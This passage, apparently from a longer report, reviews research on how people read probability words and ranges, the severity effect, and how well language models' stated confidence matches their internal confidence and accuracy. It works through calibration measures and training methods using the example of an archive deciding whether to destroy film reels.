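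Ranges avoid false precision, but readers can mistake what a range describes. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, point out that a reader may take the range in "very likely (80–95%)" as the adviser's uncertainty about this particular case, when it only defines "very likely". An adviser that firmly estimates 90% and one that is unsure where the probability lies between 80% and 95% would print the same range. Writing "about 90%, and probably between 85% and 95%" shows the archive how firm the estimate is.

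Research by Sarah Jenkins and colleagues suggests that giving a number doesn't make advisers look worse when they turn out to be wrong, though advisers may also fear that it will. When an event that forecasters had called improbable happened anyway, people found those who had given a number more credible than those who had said "unlikely".

Collins and Mandel compared forecasts given in numbers and in words in two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined following a financial adviser's forecast, learned whether it had made them richer or poorer, and rated the adviser's accuracy, trustworthiness and responsibility for the result. When a forecast of a low probability was wrong, ratings were 0.8 to 1 standard deviation more favourable for an adviser who had used a number than for one who had said "unlikely", but when it was correct, "unlikely" earned the better ratings. For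 high probabilities, the format made no clear difference in either case.

The investments were imaginary, and each participant judged only one forecast. Still, the results give an adviser no reason to avoid saying "90%" to protect its reputation. They also suggest that users' trust is a poor measure of calibration, because ratings depended mainly on whether the implied advice had worked out. Once Collins and Mandel allowed for that, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome had almost no relation to credibility.

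### Words, numbers or both

Many people find numbers difficult. Büchter and colleagues found that only 9–50% of participants who received the exact frequency of a side effect gave the correct probability when asked. But using words instead doesn't solve this problem. Both Wintle and colleagues and Mandel and Irwin found that less numerate people's interpretations of probability words also agreed less with the official meanings.

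Mandel and Irwin compared the formats most directly, in an experiment with 1,202 Canadians and Americans. Participants read an analyst's estimate of how likely it was that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. The estimate was given as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as NATO's range for that word (60–90% or 10–40%), or as both. The table covers the 902 people who had first seen NATO's full scale.

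| Format | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Share of reader's own range inside NATO's | Best estimates of 49–51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 75% | 6% |

Participants who saw only a word had looked at its definition moments earlier, yet their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. The word "half" in the forecast may have suggested that number to some of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because people in Collins and Mandel's second experiment, which didn't use the word "half", put "unlikely" at 48% on average.

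The test also favours numbers because someone who has just read "60–90%" can repeat it, although about three in ten readers missed the range even when it was in front of them. A person who can't translate "unlikely" into a percentage might still act sensibly on it, but an archive that has to compare a probability with a threshold needs the number.

Words convey small risks especially poorly. Harris and colleagues asked people to suggest a phrase for each of ten probabilities between 0.01% and 60%. Only 14 of the 94 people whose answers they analysed gave ten different phrases. Eighteen people chose "unlikely" for a 10% risk and 17 chose it for a 0.1% risk. Harris and colleagues accept that some such differences may not matter to a patient's decision, but they matter a great deal when a mistake would do 999 times as much harm as success would do good. Acting then breaks even on average at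 a risk of 0.1%, while at 10% the average loss is 99 times the possible gain.

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a probability word to a number does harm. Yang and colleagues describe a trial with 339 people in which adding a word to the numerical range raised estimates of how likely each side effect of a cancer drug was, though only four of the increases were statistically significant. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* covers two comparisons of this kind, one with mixed results and one with no effect. Mandel and Irwin found no difference in agreement.

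Agreement is therefore highest when the adviser gives a number, with or without a word, and lowest when it gives a word alone. Most patients also seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred them, alone or with words. An adviser that tells the archive "about 90%" loses no measurable clarity by leaving out "very likely", and if it keeps the phrase, it should put the number first.

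## Whether readers already adjust for severity

A fixed scale works best if readers take "unlikely" to mean the same chance whether the event is a late delivery or the loss of a film. If they read a higher probability into the word when the event is worse, a model that also picks a stronger word for grave risks raises their estimate twice. If they read a lower probability into it, they will underestimate grave risks on a fixed scale, and stronger wording might correct that. Experiments have found both patterns, with better evidence for the first, which psychologists call the severity effect.

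### Common and rare misfortunes

Serious events tend to be rarer than mild ones, which makes the effect of severity hard to isolate. Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), had a doctor use phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and asked people what probability the doctor had in mind. As Patt and Schrag summarise the results, people at first gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions, probably because they assumed these were rarer. After the experimenters told them that all the conditions were equally common, estimates rose with severity up to a point, but fell again for life-threatening conditions such as cancer.

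People read many probability phrases as higher numbers when the event is more common. For example, a "slight chance" of rain suggests a higher number in London than in Madrid. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports that this effect is strong for "possible" and for words that convey higher probabilities, both among students and professional weather forecasters who judged medical cases.

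Some medical research seems to contradict the severity effect, perhaps because readers assume that severe side effects happen less often. When Andreadis and colleagues pooled studies that specified how bad a health event was, people's average estimate for a "rare" event was 10% if it was severe and 14% if it was mild. For a "common" event, the averages were 43% and 50%. An experiment therefore has to hold frequency constant to show what severity does.

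### What the doctor meant by "possibly"

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, chose two conditions that each affected about 4% of the French population in a year. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then saying the same about deafness. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought. The best match averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. The 8-point gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.23), which psychologists would call small.

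Participants then said whether they thought the doctor had used the word because he or she was unsure or to break the news tactfully. When the condition was insomnia, 17% chose tact, compared with 60% when it was deafness.

| What participants thought "possibly" expressed | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 57% | 55% |
| Tact | 71% | 74% |

Within each row, severity makes little difference. If only 17% of participants had taken "possibly" as tact when the news was about deafness, the average for deafness would have been about 0.83 × 55% + 0.17 × 74% = 58%, and the severity effect would have disappeared. Someone who believes that the doctor is saying "possibly" to soften bad news assumes that the doctor is fairly sure.

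Readers can reasonably suspect that a speaker is hedging out of tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of American speech in which 39% of probability terms served politeness instead of conveying likelihood. But participants in their study answered the question about tact after giving their ratings, and some who had rated deafness as highly probable may have chosen tact to justify that rating.

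In an experiment reported in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension* (Clelland, 2022), 673 people read that "a few", "some", "many" or "most" people who took a drug suffered insomnia or deafness. More of them took the wording as tactful when the side effect was deafness (40%) than when it was insomnia (31%). Severity had no significant effect on how likely they thought the side effect was, though the result only just missed the usual cut-off (p = 0.051). This is some evidence against the politeness explanation, but too close to the cut-off to refute it.

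### An island with and without cliffs

In *Communicating environmental risks* (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner held frequency constant more neatly, by varying the consequences of one event rather than comparing two events. Readers learned that a rise in sea level around an island was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". In one version, the rise would make the island disappear. In the other, high cliffs protected the island, so it would do little harm. Readers then gave the phrase a numerical probability.

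Cliffs don't affect the sea, so a reader who treats the phrase as a plain statement of probability should give the same number in both versions. But people gave higher numbers when the island would disappear. The frequency of the event can't explain the difference, and tact is a less plausible explanation for a forecast about an island than for a doctor's words to a patient.

Harris and Corner's preferred explanation is that people may lean, without noticing, towards the less harmful of two possible errors. An islander who overestimates the danger may pay for an unnecessary sea wall, while one who underestimates it may lose everything. Weber and Hilton had suggested a similar "worry effect", in which grave events draw attention to higher probabilities.

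Professional forecasters also show a severity effect when they choose the words. In two experiments published in 2024, 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia read numerical likelihoods for the effects of heavy rain or flooding and marked a warning on a grid. The grid had separate axes for likelihood and severity, so they could express severity without changing the likelihood rating. Many still gave severe effects a higher likelihood rating. The effect appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia in the first experiment, and in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines in the second.

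Few of these forecasters seemed to be raising their likelihood ratings for severe events on purpose. When asked directly in the second experiment, only 17–32% in each country preferred to do so. They may also have had a sensible reason, since severe floods are rarer than minor ones and a 40% chance of one is therefore high compared with what usually happens.

### Numbers help less than one might hope

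The severity effect also appeared in a study by Clelland that stated risks as numbers instead of vague words. Clelland asked 697 people to imagine a trip to Sierra Leone before which a doctor told them their risk of catching either Lyme disease or Ebola, as a ratio such as 1 in 7 or 10 in 70. On average, they overestimated the risk of Lyme disease by 13.7 percentage points and the risk of Ebola by 18.9. Relative to the spread of answers, this difference (d = 0.24) is about as large as the one Bonnefon and Villejoubert found for "possibly".

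Severity may not explain the whole effect. Participants may have thought Ebola was more common in Sierra Leone because many people associate the country with the epidemic that began in 2014. Clelland also asked participants for their own opinion of the risk, and someone can understand "1 in 7" and still think the doctor is wrong. The form of the ratio mattered more than the disease. Participants overestimated the risk by an average of 21.2 points with ratios like "1 in 7", compared with 11.4 points with ratios like "10 in 70".

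People also read tact into numerical probabilities. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, gave people statements such as a 50% probability that their stocks would lose value. Some took the figure as an estimate and others as a way of softening bad news, and the two groups perceived the risk differently. The same happened with 30%, 70% and ratios such as 1 chance in 3.

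An adviser that writes "a 20% risk" therefore can't assume that every reader will act as if the risk is 20%. But differences of 5 to 8 percentage points are small compared with how widely readers disagree about what a word like "unlikely" means.

### When the speaker is an AI system

The three explanations lead to different predictions about an AI adviser. If the severity effect comes from tact, it should shrink when readers think a machine has no reason to spare their feelings. If it comes from readers guarding against the harm of underestimating a danger, it should change little with an AI adviser, because the reader suffers the loss whoever gave the advice. If it comes from readers' beliefs about how common an event is, the adviser can reduce it by telling them how often such events happen.

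Readers may well expect tact from a chatbot. Developers train these systems to be considerate, and a user who has watched one soften criticism of a business plan could suspect it of softening a diagnosis. According to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, people who assume that a speaker is polite or cautious adjust the numbers they attach to the speaker's statements. Sirota and Juanchich varied this assumption by describing some speakers as blunt and others as tactful. Their speakers and Bonnefon and Villejoubert's doctor were all human, so the predictions for an AI adviser are still guesses.

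Bonnefon and Villejoubert found no severity effect among the 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions. They recommend making sure that speaker and listener agree on what a probability phrase is for. An AI adviser could do this without knowing whether readers already adjust for severity, by writing, "I am not softening this. I think the risk is about 20%."

### The case for discounting

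Patt and Schrag's experiment suggests that readers do adjust for severity. Students acting as forecasters tended to use stronger terms for a hurricane than for equally likely snow flurries. Other students, acting as television viewers, read that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. They most often chose 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the flurries.

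Patt and Schrag concluded that speakers exaggerate serious risks, listeners expect this and discount for it, and the two roughly cancel out. A fixed scale stops speakers from exaggerating, so if listeners go on discounting, they will underestimate the worst dangers.

In their illustration, a hurricane that would do $10 million of damage has a 10% chance of striking, so the expected loss is $1 million. Viewers who discount the warning think the chance is 5% and prepare for a loss of $500,000. Flurries that would do $10,000 of damage are also 10% likely, so the expected loss is $1,000, but viewers think the chance is 15% and expect to lose $1,500. The $500 overestimate barely offsets the $500,000 underestimate, and people prepare for a combined loss of $501,500 when the expected loss is $1,001,000. Fairly priced hurricane insurance would seem overpriced to them, so they would buy too little.

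This is a serious objection to fixed scales, but the evidence for it is weak. Patt and Schrag made up the 5% and 15% as an illustration. The phrase their students read covered everything from 1% to 33% on the climate panel's scale at the time, so both of the students' most common answers fit it. Hurricanes and flurries also differ in more than the damage they do, and students who thought that hurricanes rarely reach Boston had a reason to give a lower number. Harris and Corner used the same phrase, kept the event the same, and found that readers gave higher numbers when the outcome was more severe. The Southeast Asian forecasters didn't discount either. They gave higher numbers for severe effects when they turned warnings into percentages, even though many of them had exaggerated in the same way when they wrote warnings.

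On balance, readers are more likely to inflate a grave risk than to discount it. The main reason for doubt is that Weber and Hilton found a drop in estimates for life-threatening conditions, and some of the most important decisions here are about life and death. Patt and Schrag wanted scientists to print the probability range beside each term and to encourage careful reading, which anyone using a fixed scale can do. They didn't recommend stronger words for graver risks.

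### Two adjustments at once

Suppose a patient asks an AI adviser about an operation that has a 20% risk of causing permanent deafness in one ear. The patient considers that loss twice as bad as a successful operation would be good. By the threshold formula, the operation is worthwhile if the risk is below 1/(1 + 2), or about 33%, so at 20% the patient should have it.

The adviser can write "unlikely", which fits Directive 203's scale and which people take to mean about 18% on average. Or, because deafness is serious, it can move up to "possible", which people take to mean about 43%. The table shows what the patient would then believe with no adjustment for severity, with the 8-point adjustment Bonnefon and Villejoubert measured, and with the 5-point discount from Patt and Schrag's illustration.

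| Patient's adjustment for severity | Adviser writes "unlikely" | Adviser writes "possible" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 43% |
| Adds 8 points | 26% | 51% |
| Subtracts 5 points | 13% | 38% |

When the adviser says "unlikely", the patient's estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true risk, and the patient always has the operation. A patient who hears "possible" overestimates the risk by at least 18 points and always refuses. If the adviser and the patient both adjust upwards for severity, the patient takes a one-in-five risk for an even chance.

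The bottom row matters most for the dispute between the two views. Even if readers discount grave warnings, a stronger word would overcorrect, because the patient's estimate is only 7 points too low and changing "unlikely" to "possible" raises it by about 25. Saying "about 20%" would correct the estimate better than either word.

These figures are rough. Bonnefon and Villejoubert measured the 8-point gap with "possibly", and it might be smaller or larger with "unlikely". But only an adjustment of more than 15 points would make a patient who reads "unlikely" refuse the operation.

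Probability estimates can also rise as people pass a message on. In *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024) set up chains of five to seven stages in which each group of participants turned the previous group's word into a number or its number into a word. The probability tended to rise along the chain, whether the event was severe, mild or even positive. They suggest that mentioning an event draws attention to its happening. A curator at the archive who passes on "very likely complete" may therefore leave colleagues more confident in the scans than the adviser was, and so more willing to destroy the reels. An adviser can reduce this risk by giving a number and mentioning both outcomes, for example "90% likely to be complete, with a 10% chance that footage is missing".

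A second AI system could add to the error. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to put numbers on probability words presented without context. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, against about 37% in the human benchmark. A model that summarised the adviser's message for the patient and turned "possible" back into a number might give the chance as about even before anyone had adjusted for severity.

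### Severe and irreversible

In most of these experiments, the worse outcome also tends to last longer. Deafness is often permanent, while insomnia often passes. An island that has disappeared under the sea is gone for good, while one behind cliffs is still there. Readers may have been responding partly to permanence, and these comparisons can't separate its effect from that of severity. A better test would compare two losses that people consider equally bad, only one of which is permanent, such as several months of severe hearing loss and a slight loss for life.

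The experiments also concern things that happen to people, such as illness and bad weather, whereas an irreversible action is something the reader chooses. A curator who overestimates the chance of missing footage loses some vault space for a while and can change course later, but one who underestimates it may destroy the only copy. If people lean towards the less harmful error, as Harris and Corner suggest, they should inflate a risk more before an action they can't undo than before one they can, even when the immediate damage is the same. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

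## Whether language models' words match what they know

If an adviser is right only 70% of the time when it writes "about 90%", a curator can understand the phrase exactly as intended and still lose footage. Rules about phrasing can't fix that, because a fixed scale, softer wording and a separate recommendation all depend on the model having a sensible estimate and expressing it accurately. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that many models fail to do one or both, though some do much better than others.

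### Three gaps

Suppose a model reads the scanning contractor's log and its internal confidence that the scans are complete is 80%, but its answers on logs like this one are right only 70% of the time. It writes that the scans are "almost certainly" complete, which means 95–99% on Directive 203's scale. The curator takes the phrase to mean 90%. The model's internal confidence is 10 points too high, its wording adds at least 15 more, and the curator's reading takes off at least 5. The curator ends up 20 points too confident and can't tell where the error came from.

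| Gap | What researchers compare | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence and accuracy | How strongly the model favours its answers, and how often they are right | Expected calibration error |
| Wording and internal confidence | How sure the text sounds, and how strongly the model favours the answer | Faithfulness score |
| Reading and wording | The number a reader takes from a phrase, and the number the writer meant | Difference between the two numbers |

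A developer who corrected only the wording would have this model write "about 80%", which is still 10 points too high.

Researchers estimate a language model's internal confidence in two main ways. Before the model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it calculates a probability for every candidate. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" shows how strongly the model favours answer B. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers also ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree.

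Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures how stable the answer is, not how good the evidence is. If the contractor's log wrongly lists the scans as complete, a model that reads it ten times may repeat the mistake each time.

Users can also ask the model how sure it is. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that the reply may reflect a style of communication learned in training rather than what the model knows. They compared 24 ways of estimating confidence from a model's visible output, and none did best everywhere.

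### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Suppose an adviser has judged ten film collections.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
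|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 5 points |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 5 points |

The error is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11, so confidence differs from accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. It counts mistakes in both directions, and this adviser was overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 70%. With only ten answers, chance could explain the whole error, so real tests use hundreds or thousands.

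Researchers usually also report AUROC, which measures how well an adviser's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They pair every right answer with every wrong one and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Here the total is 12.5 out of 21 pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.60. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

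Average calibration error can hide the errors that matter most for irreversible actions. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 answers and is perfectly calibrated except on 20 of them, where it states 99% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. Those 20 add 0.02 × 0.19, or less than 0.004, to its calibration error. An archive with the only copy has a threshold of 97%, so it would act on exactly those 20 answers.

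### Two definitions from 2024

In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues proposed a definition of linguistic calibration that covers all three gaps. As Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) summarise it in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a statement of confidence is calibrated if it lets its readers make calibrated forecasts. For example, if curators read an adviser's reports on many collections, about 80% of the collections they give an 80% chance of having complete scans should turn out to have them. Because the definition depends on readers' forecasts, an adviser with an accurate estimate can still be miscalibrated if people misread its words.

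The same year, Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva defined faithful uncertainty, which compares a model's wording only with its own internal confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, give the score for a response as

F = 1 − average of |D − C|,

taken over the claims in the response. C is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim, and D is how decisive the claim sounds, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model names the same person as a film's director in six of ten attempts and names someone else in the other four, so that C is 0.6. If it flatly states the name, D is 1 and the score is 0.6. If it writes that this person "probably" directed the film, and D is 0.7, the score is 0.9.

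To compare models, researchers average the scores within bands of internal confidence and then across the bands. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because internal confidence averages about 0.5 across bands that run evenly from 0 to 1. A model that hedges at random gets about the same. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording follows their internal confidence only weakly.

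An AI judge usually supplies D and could introduce its own errors. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one such judge's ratings of short answers with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.88, which is high enough for comparing models.

Wording can be faithful to a model's confidence even when the answer is wrong, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) stresses. The model that misread the log ten times would be perfectly faithful if it wrote "certainly complete". Before an irreversible action, the archive needs wording that tracks accuracy, and faithful wording does that only if the model's internal confidence is well calibrated.

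### How much the hedges reveal

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested whether models hedge more when they are wrong. To turn hedges into numbers, they had four models write sentences with different degrees of confidence and five people rate how confident each of 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They then used ratings from this exercise to train a small program that estimates how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task.

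They then gave models hard factual questions, once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The calibration errors below exclude questions that a model declined to answer.

| Model | Calibration error, no instruction | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
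| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Without the instruction, GPT-5's wording was almost no guide to which answers were right, and the instruction barely helped. But it cut Claude Sonnet 4's error by almost two thirds, so Claude could tell many of its right answers from its wrong ones but didn't show this by default. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. GPT-5's hedges improved when it spent about 1,000 tokens reasoning about each question instead of none.

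The ratings probably understate how much readers disagree, because Tao and colleagues discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its confidence level. They kept 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences for their final test set. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but others may have come from people who read "I believe" differently.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 small and medium-sized open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Of four measures of confidence, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, then hedges in the wording, then stated percentages. The models' internal signals contained useful information about their accuracy that their words only partly conveyed.

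Asking models to describe their confidence also seemed to make their token probabilities less well calibrated. The calibration error averaged 0.11 when a model only had to choose an answer, and 0.28 when it also had to describe its confidence. Models sometimes claimed less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer, which makes no sense because a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

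The result reversed in a smaller check where models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Hedges were slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, with calibration errors of 0.49 and 0.54. Token probabilities also depend on how natural a phrase is, so a model may assign a low probability to a correct answer with unusual wording. Advice about destroying film is more like these open questions than like multiple choice, and neither hedges nor token probabilities were calibrated well enough on them to rely on.

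The hedges did better than the stated percentages on the multiple-choice questions, which weakens the case for an adviser always giving a number. The experiments on people found that numbers are easier for readers to interpret, but a clear number doesn't help if it is inaccurate. These models had at most 32 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and calibration improved with size. The result is a reason to test a model's percentages before using them.

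The models were best calibrated in English, although the difference between English and French wasn't statistically significant. Up to ten native speakers of each language also rated how confident AI-written answers sounded. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers heard less in confident ones. A literal Italian translation of "I'm not sure, but the scans may be complete" could therefore sound more reassuring to an Italian curator than the original would to an English one.

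Newer models may have narrowed some of these gaps. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their predecessors at judging whether texts were faithful to their sources, and found that the newer models' verdicts agreed better with their stated confidence. This is greater consistency between two of a model's outputs, which can agree even when the verdict is wrong.

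### How models and people read the same words

Two 2026 comparisons of language models with people seem to contradict each other. Petridis and colleagues found that models read probability words much as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues found in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* that "very likely" corresponded to a probability of 36% for GPT-4o, compared with 85% for people.

Petridis and colleagues compared the probabilities that 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, assigned to 11 expressions with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave somewhat higher probabilities for most of the rest. If "likely" and "unlikely" are exact opposites, their probabilities should add up to 100%. They added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people, so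 the models used the words more symmetrically.

Researchers also tested whether models convert consistently between probabilities and words. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that describes it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word stands for. The leading models usually gave a number close to the original, but a few models did no better than chance. An adviser built on one of those models might describe a 90% chance as "likely" and later, when summarising its own report, turn "likely" into a quite different number.

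Duan and colleagues collected GPT-4o's hedged answers to science questions and worked out which value for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were right. Their 36% for "very likely" reflects how accurate GPT-4o was when it used the phrase, not what number it would give if asked to define it. A person can likewise know what "very likely" means and still use it for bad guesses.

The values for individual phrases are unreliable. "Likely" was exactly 0%, and "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" were all 35.5%, which suggests there were too few examples to tell them apart. Duan and colleagues trained on just 300 questions from each set, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The broader finding is more convincing. On one set of school maths problems, giving GPT-4o's hedges the values people assign them predicted right answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. Using fitted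 values instead raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

A developer could use fitted values internally to decide when an agent should stop and ask. But the curator will still read "very likely" as something like 85%, so to help the curator, the model has to change which words it uses.

Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Catarina Belem and colleagues that models take the same uncertainty phrase to mean a higher probability when they rate the accompanying claim as true. People did this much less. A model summarising another model's report that "the scans are probably complete" might therefore make the claim stronger or weaker, depending on whether it rates the claim as true.

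### Turning a known probability into words

In all those tests a model had to judge a question as well as express its confidence. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues removed the first task by giving models the probabilities. They simulated a forecasting program that produces 100 slightly different estimates of the chance of an event, for example clustered around 85%. A model read the list and picked one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

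The study combined ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of precision. The precision level represented how much data was behind the estimate, with more data giving figures that were closer together. The study tested nine models on all 100 combinations in six imagined scenarios, at ten settings of temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output), and repeated each test ten times.

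The score mainly measures whether stronger terms go with higher numbers. It is based on how often this holds across pairs of cases that a model described with different terms, with a deduction for terms the model never used. A score of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the words were correct.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and chose the same words every time it was given the same list. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.78 and 0.70, and the other models did worse. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also checked the words against published probability ranges. GPT-5.4's choices were on average 8 points from the middle of the range, while weaker models' errors ranged from 24 to 41 points. GPT-5.4 can evidently keep to a fixed scale of likelihood words when it is given a list of estimates.

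GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on expressing how certain the estimate was, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them used middling terms such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", whatever the list looked like. Telling the models the central probability and the amount of data left them nothing to calculate but didn't help, so their difficulty seems to be choosing the words.

The test itself may explain part of the low score. For lists centred on 85%, the standard deviation of the figures ranged from about 1 to 5 points, so even the least precise lists were fairly precise. A model could reasonably call all of them "highly certain", but it would lose marks for not using the other terms. For the same amount of data, figures near 5% or 95% also cluster more tightly than figures near 50%, and the models could detect the clustering more easily than the data behind it. When Cerda-Mardini and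 colleagues scored the answers by spread instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

Of the six settings, three were high stakes (floods, cancer and severe allergic reactions), one was medium (gambling), and two were low (restaurant tips and hikes to see the northern lights). The setting affected some models' scores, but higher stakes had no consistent effect across the nine models, and GPT-5.4's scores hardly varied. With so few settings, the test could have missed a small effect. The models also had to choose from a list and say nothing else, so the test can't show whether they would add warnings or recommend delay in a real conversation.

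### What "somewhat certain" can cost

A statement of analytic confidence matters most when an archive can still check something before it acts. Suppose two archives each hold the only copy of their films, so a mistake would do 30 times as much harm as success would do good, and an adviser gives both a 98% chance that the scans are complete. At the first archive, the adviser has compared a large sample frame by frame, and another afternoon of checking wouldn't change its estimate. At the second, it has read only the contractor's log. An afternoon of spot checks there has a 75% chance of raising the estimate to 99.5% and a 25% chance of lowering it to 93.5%, which average out to 98%.

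As in the earlier example with these figures, destroying the reels now is worth 0.38 to either archive.

If the archive with only a log does the spot checks first, it will destroy the reels if its estimate comes out at 99.5%, which is worth 0.995 − 0.005 × 30 = 0.845, and keep them if it comes out at 93.5%, which is worth 0. The average is 0.75 × 0.845, or about 0.63, so the checks are worth up to 0.25 to this archive. They are worth nothing to the other. If an adviser calls both archives' estimates "somewhat certain", neither archive can tell from that whether the checks would help.

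A developer can partly avoid the problem by having the model describe its evidence instead of grading it, as in the full message to the archive that held the only copy. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues didn't test such explanations, so their study doesn't measure how well models write them.

### Training on hedges that match repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues trained models to choose hedges that fit their internal confidence. Their method has five steps:

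1. Ask the model each question ten times.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. Look up the hedge for that share in a table based on how people read such words. For example, 55–70% is "likely" and 80–90% is "very likely".
4. Have another model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the results, which means training it further on these examples so that it learns to produce such answers in one go.

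The training doesn't require correct answers, because the hedges are based on how consistent the model's own answers are. It raised the faithfulness score of a model with 13 billion parameters from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions like those in its training, while asking the model to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. A version that predicted a number instead of writing a hedge scored 0.81. Faithfulness also rose on two other sets of trivia questions. Accuracy on the original set fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

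The table suits irreversible decisions poorly because it uses "certain" for everything above 90%. The archive with the only copy would get the same word at 91%, when it should keep its reels, and at 99%, when it should destroy them. The table also uses "impossible" for anything up to 10%. About a third of the trained model's answers had that hedge, which sounds odd when the answer is the model's best guess. Other hedges worked about as well in training, so a developer could replace these with a finer scale or with numbers.

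The method matches a model's wording to its internal confidence but does not make that confidence more accurate. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model which is consistently wrong will still sound sure. They tested only short factual answers from models with up to 13 billion parameters. When Tao and colleagues tried a similar method on Qwen3-8B, the model's calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on one set of questions but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on a harder one.

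### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another method ties confidence to the truth. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training makes the attempts that earn high rewards more common. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a version in which the model reasons, answers and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. A checker sets z to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is

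R = z − (c − z)².

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 95% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. Stating 70% gives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible. A model that is right with probability p does best by stating confidence c = p. Its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so it can't gain by deliberately giving bad answers with low confidence.

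The training then compares several attempts at the same problem and shifts the model towards those that beat the average. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, which was trained only on maths.

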